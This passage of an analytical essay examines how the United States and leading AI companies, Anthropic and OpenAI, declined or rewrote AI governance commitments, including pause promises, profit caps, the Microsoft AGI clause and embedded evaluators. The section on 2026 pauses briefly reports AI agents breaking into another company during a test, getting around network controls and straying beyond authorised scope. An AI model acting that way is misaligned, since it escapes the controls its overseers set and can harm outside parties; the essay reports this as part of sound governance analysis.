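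Describing American aims on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met again in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November, and he also warned against illusions about the countries' differences. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that in September Trump agreed to the warning channel but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

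The terms announced by then committed each government to talk to the other and warn it, but did not limit what either could build. They bind the United States about as much as the Paris declaration would have, but Washington chose the other party and the subject instead of joining a text that dozens of governments had negotiated.

### Refusing new rules and breaking old ones

None of these refusals overturned an existing rule. The Paris declaration was new and voluntary, and the UN has never had authority over AI that the United States could take away. Few rules on AI existed at all. A state that declines a new obligation may be satisfied with the existing order, and may even be defending it against change. Stephen Weymouth, in the collection introduced by Leeds and colleagues, argues that existing economic institutions are not suited to governing AI. He expects governments and technology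 companies to form rival alliances that restrict trade more than they open it.

The export controls on chips come closer to a break with existing arrangements. In October 2022 Joe Biden's government barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them, and it later persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own equipment sales. WTO rules forbid most limits on the quantity of exports but allow exceptions for national security. China complained to the WTO that December. The United States replied that the WTO could not judge a question of national security, and later proposed writing that position into the rules for every member. Whether the controls broke the rules depends on how far the exception reaches, but the United States did turn away from the open trade in technology that it had promoted for decades.

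The timing makes it hard to blame the American lead in AI for the refusals. The United States was already ahead in November 2023, when it signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park with China and 26 other countries, and in March 2024, when it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote. American policy changed in January 2025 because a new administration took office. That administration also rejected international authority over climate, health and trade, where the United States had no comparable new advantage. Britain, which did not lead in AI, also refused to sign the Paris declaration, saying that it was too vague about global governance and national security.

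The lead provided some of the motive. Vance and Trump both said that rules might make the United States lose its position, and a government with no AI industry would have had less reason to worry. But they feared losing the lead, which is different from believing it was large enough for the United States to do without other countries. A state that believed this would have little reason to set up a warning channel with its main rival.

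American chip policy has also been too inconsistent for a bid for lasting dominance. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip that earlier rules had kept out of the country, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Forethought had predicted that domestic commercial pressure would make it hard to stop technology from spreading. The original controls fit the motive that Cooley and colleagues identified. Biden, who was supporting new international rules on AI at the time, imposed them to stop China from catching up.

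## AI companies that rewrote their own commitments

Two of the leading AI companies have also changed rules they wrote for themselves. A company can drop its own rule more easily than a state can leave a treaty. Its board can usually rewrite the rule without anyone else's consent, so the company risks losing trust more than it risks retaliation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, narrowed a promise to pause development. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, changed or abandoned promises about rivals, investors and its main partner.

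### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted AI models into levels by how much harm they could do. Each higher level required stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could build them faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It added in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe.

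The exception was wider by May 2025, when version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* said the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) made any promise to delay depend on competitors:

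| Anthropic's safeguards are not ready, and | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| it is clearly ahead | Pause | Delay, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead" |
| all close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| a close rival lacks strong safeguards | Pause | No promise to delay |

The new promises cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could produce two years of AI progress in one year. The first row applies only if Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

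The size of the lead limits how long the pause can last. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and considers three months the smallest significant lead. If it stops and a rival continues, the promise expires after three months, whether or not the safeguards are ready. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for industry-wide action. Washington had turned towards competitiveness, and one company might not be able to build the strongest safeguards alone. The policy adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive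 told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The argument about competitors is reasonable, but it was just as available in 2023, when Anthropic rejected it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gave the company credit for announcing the change in advance, but thought it had broken promises that people had relied on and made future agreements among companies and governments harder. Earlier, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* had called the company's presentation misleading because the policy did not strictly require a pause and Anthropic was unlikely to pause. The 2023 text uses the word "commit", so Mowshowitz is right that readers could fairly believe Anthropic had made a promise, though the commenter came closer to predicting what the company would do.

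The old rule was also flawed, because forcing a company to stop when it declares that a model has crossed a threshold gives it a reason not to declare it. Version 3.0 relies more on disclosure, with a risk report every three to six months and public safety goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding". According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one of these goals in October, almost three months early, by finishing an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. But a company that sets its own goals can choose ones it expects to meet, so this is weaker evidence than keeping a promise that required a sacrifice would be.

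### Three promises at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It made its promises over the following years, as it took in outside money.

| Promise | Original terms | What changed | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help a safer rival | Charter, 2018 | New principles of April 2026 omit it | The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 |
| Limit investors' profit | Cap of 100 times the investment for the first investors, 2019 | Cap ended in October 2025 | The nonprofit owns shares and appoints the company's board |
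| Keep AGI out of Microsoft's hands | Microsoft's licence excluded AGI | Licence extended past AGI in October 2025, payments separated from AGI in April 2026 | Licence until 2032, payments until 2030 |

In the Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The promise was always hard to enforce, because OpenAI would have decided for itself whether a rival was safe enough and close enough to AGI.

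Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles no longer commit OpenAI to step aside. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had written that month that the answer to AGI's "ring of power" was to share the technology widely so that "no one" had the ring. This is a real argument against helping one project win, however safe that project seems, but it also suits a company that wants to keep selling its products. OpenAI has not said whether the Charter's promise still binds it.

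OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explained that the cap on investors' returns was meant to reduce the company's temptation to "capture value without bound" and release something catastrophic. Suppose an early investor put in $10 million under a cap of 100 times. If the stake later became worth $3 billion, the investor could keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. If the stake was worth only $500 million, the investor could keep all of it.

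In May 2025 Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many strong competitors. OpenAI replaced it with ordinary shares that October. The nonprofit received about 26 percent of the company and a right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*).

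OpenAI and Microsoft changed their terms by agreement. Originally, OpenAI's board could declare that the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft would have no rights to that technology. In October 2025 the companies gave that decision to an outside panel and let Microsoft use post-AGI models too, but some payments still depended on the panel's finding. On 27 February 2026 they said the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. Two months later Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison (2026) took to mean the end of the AGI clause.

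OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, now up to a fixed total, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI also gained the right to sell through any cloud company. Unlike Anthropic's revision, this was a trade between two partners, but the public had no say in it. The nonprofit was supposed to keep control of AGI partly by excluding it from the licence.

### Advantage or competition

In the earlier comparison of states, an advantage makes the alternative to the rules more attractive, while competition makes the limits harder to keep. Anthropic's change looks more like a response to competition. The company said rivals might overtake a careful developer, and it retained a promise to delay if it was far ahead. In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, it blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

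Competition also explains much of OpenAI's restructuring, because the company needed enormous sums for computers and investors disliked the cap. But Altman's reasoning doesn't address what happens if OpenAI does come to dominate AGI. The cap was designed for that situation and would no longer be there.

There is some evidence for the other explanation. In its new principles, OpenAI called itself "a much larger force in the world" than it had been a few years before, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. A company with hundreds of millions of users gives up far more by offering to help a rival than a small laboratory does. But OpenAI still had rivals, so its growth gave it more to lose by keeping the promise without making the promise unnecessary. Companies also have reason to blame competition, since doing so makes their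 choices look forced.

A larger lead would affect the two kinds of promise differently. A company that is twelve months ahead can pause for three months and still be nine months ahead, while one that is a month ahead would end up two months behind. The company with the larger lead may still refuse to pause if it would lose large profits or thinks a little more speed would put it too far ahead for rivals to catch up.

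Sharing profits gets harder for a company to accept as its lead grows. A company with close competitors may earn too little to owe anything. If it pulls far ahead, it owes the most when it depends least on the investors, customers and partners who might punish it for refusing. Athens was in this position once its allies had given up their ships.

### Binding companies before the profits arrive

*The Windfall Clause* (2019), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies promise to donate a significant part of any future "extremely large profits", meaning profits they could not earn without an economically transformative breakthrough in AI. The money would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to harm caused by the AI that generated the profits.

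The proposal relies on a promise costing a company less when it is made than it may cost later. In a hypothetical version, a company owes 20 percent of its yearly profits above $1 trillion, so it would owe $400 billion in a year when it earned $3 trillion. A company that sees one chance in a thousand of such profits would value the obligation at about $400 million a year when it signs, a thousandth of what it would owe once the profits arrived.

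*Democratising AI* (2023) calls the clause a middle-ground approach and reports concern that taxes might not be enough if a few companies earned monopoly profits. Signing would also let a company show it was serious about the common good. But a company that signed alone might find it harder to raise money than its rivals.

Enforcement is the larger problem. The paper considers whether the law permits such a promise. A binding contract would give someone the right to sue, but the company could still move profits into a business that never signed, or argue for years about what counts as profit. A government that depended on the company's technology might hesitate to put pressure on it. Courts can hold a company to a contract in a way that no court can hold a leading state to a treaty, but they might struggle to do so if the company were as powerful as the clause assumes.

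OpenAI's profit cap resembled the Windfall Clause. It lasted only about six years, even though it was part of the company's legal structure and investors had accepted it in advance. OpenAI was still losing money when it dropped the cap, so there was not yet any windfall to share. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the restructuring and obtained conditions on safety and the nonprofit's control, but they allowed OpenAI to remove the cap. A stronger clause would need to give a beneficiary its own right to refuse changes.

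### Pauses and outside evaluators in 2026

Both companies also showed restraint in 2026 when none of their own rules clearly required it. In July a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. It announced a wider pause in September after another agent got around its network controls. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

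Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The company's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One day's share price is weak evidence, but the rise does not suggest that investors expected the pause to ruin the company.

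These decisions count against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. They are weaker evidence that companies will keep rules, because each company chose when to stop and can choose when to start again. Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that the company could pause whenever it thought fit, even if its policy did not require it. OpenAI's pauses also followed incidents that had made continuing more dangerous and more embarrassing. Anthropic's November pause covers general release, which is less than the pause in training it promised in 2023.

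The pledges on outside evaluators are easier to check. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic has largely kept its promise. It first named the consulting firm Accenture, an awkward choice because the two already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties. In October, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. It also gave up the right to block their reports, except for narrow categories of information such as customer data, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers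 employee-level access*.

OpenAI has only partly kept its promise. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but concluded that the arrangement fell short of employee-level access. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled the less demanding voluntary accord that AI companies had signed at the White House on 29 September.

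A dispute in October also raised doubts about how freely OpenAI's staff could talk to outsiders. The company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

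Even good access has limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. Evaluators can publish what they find, but neither company lets them stop a training run or a release.
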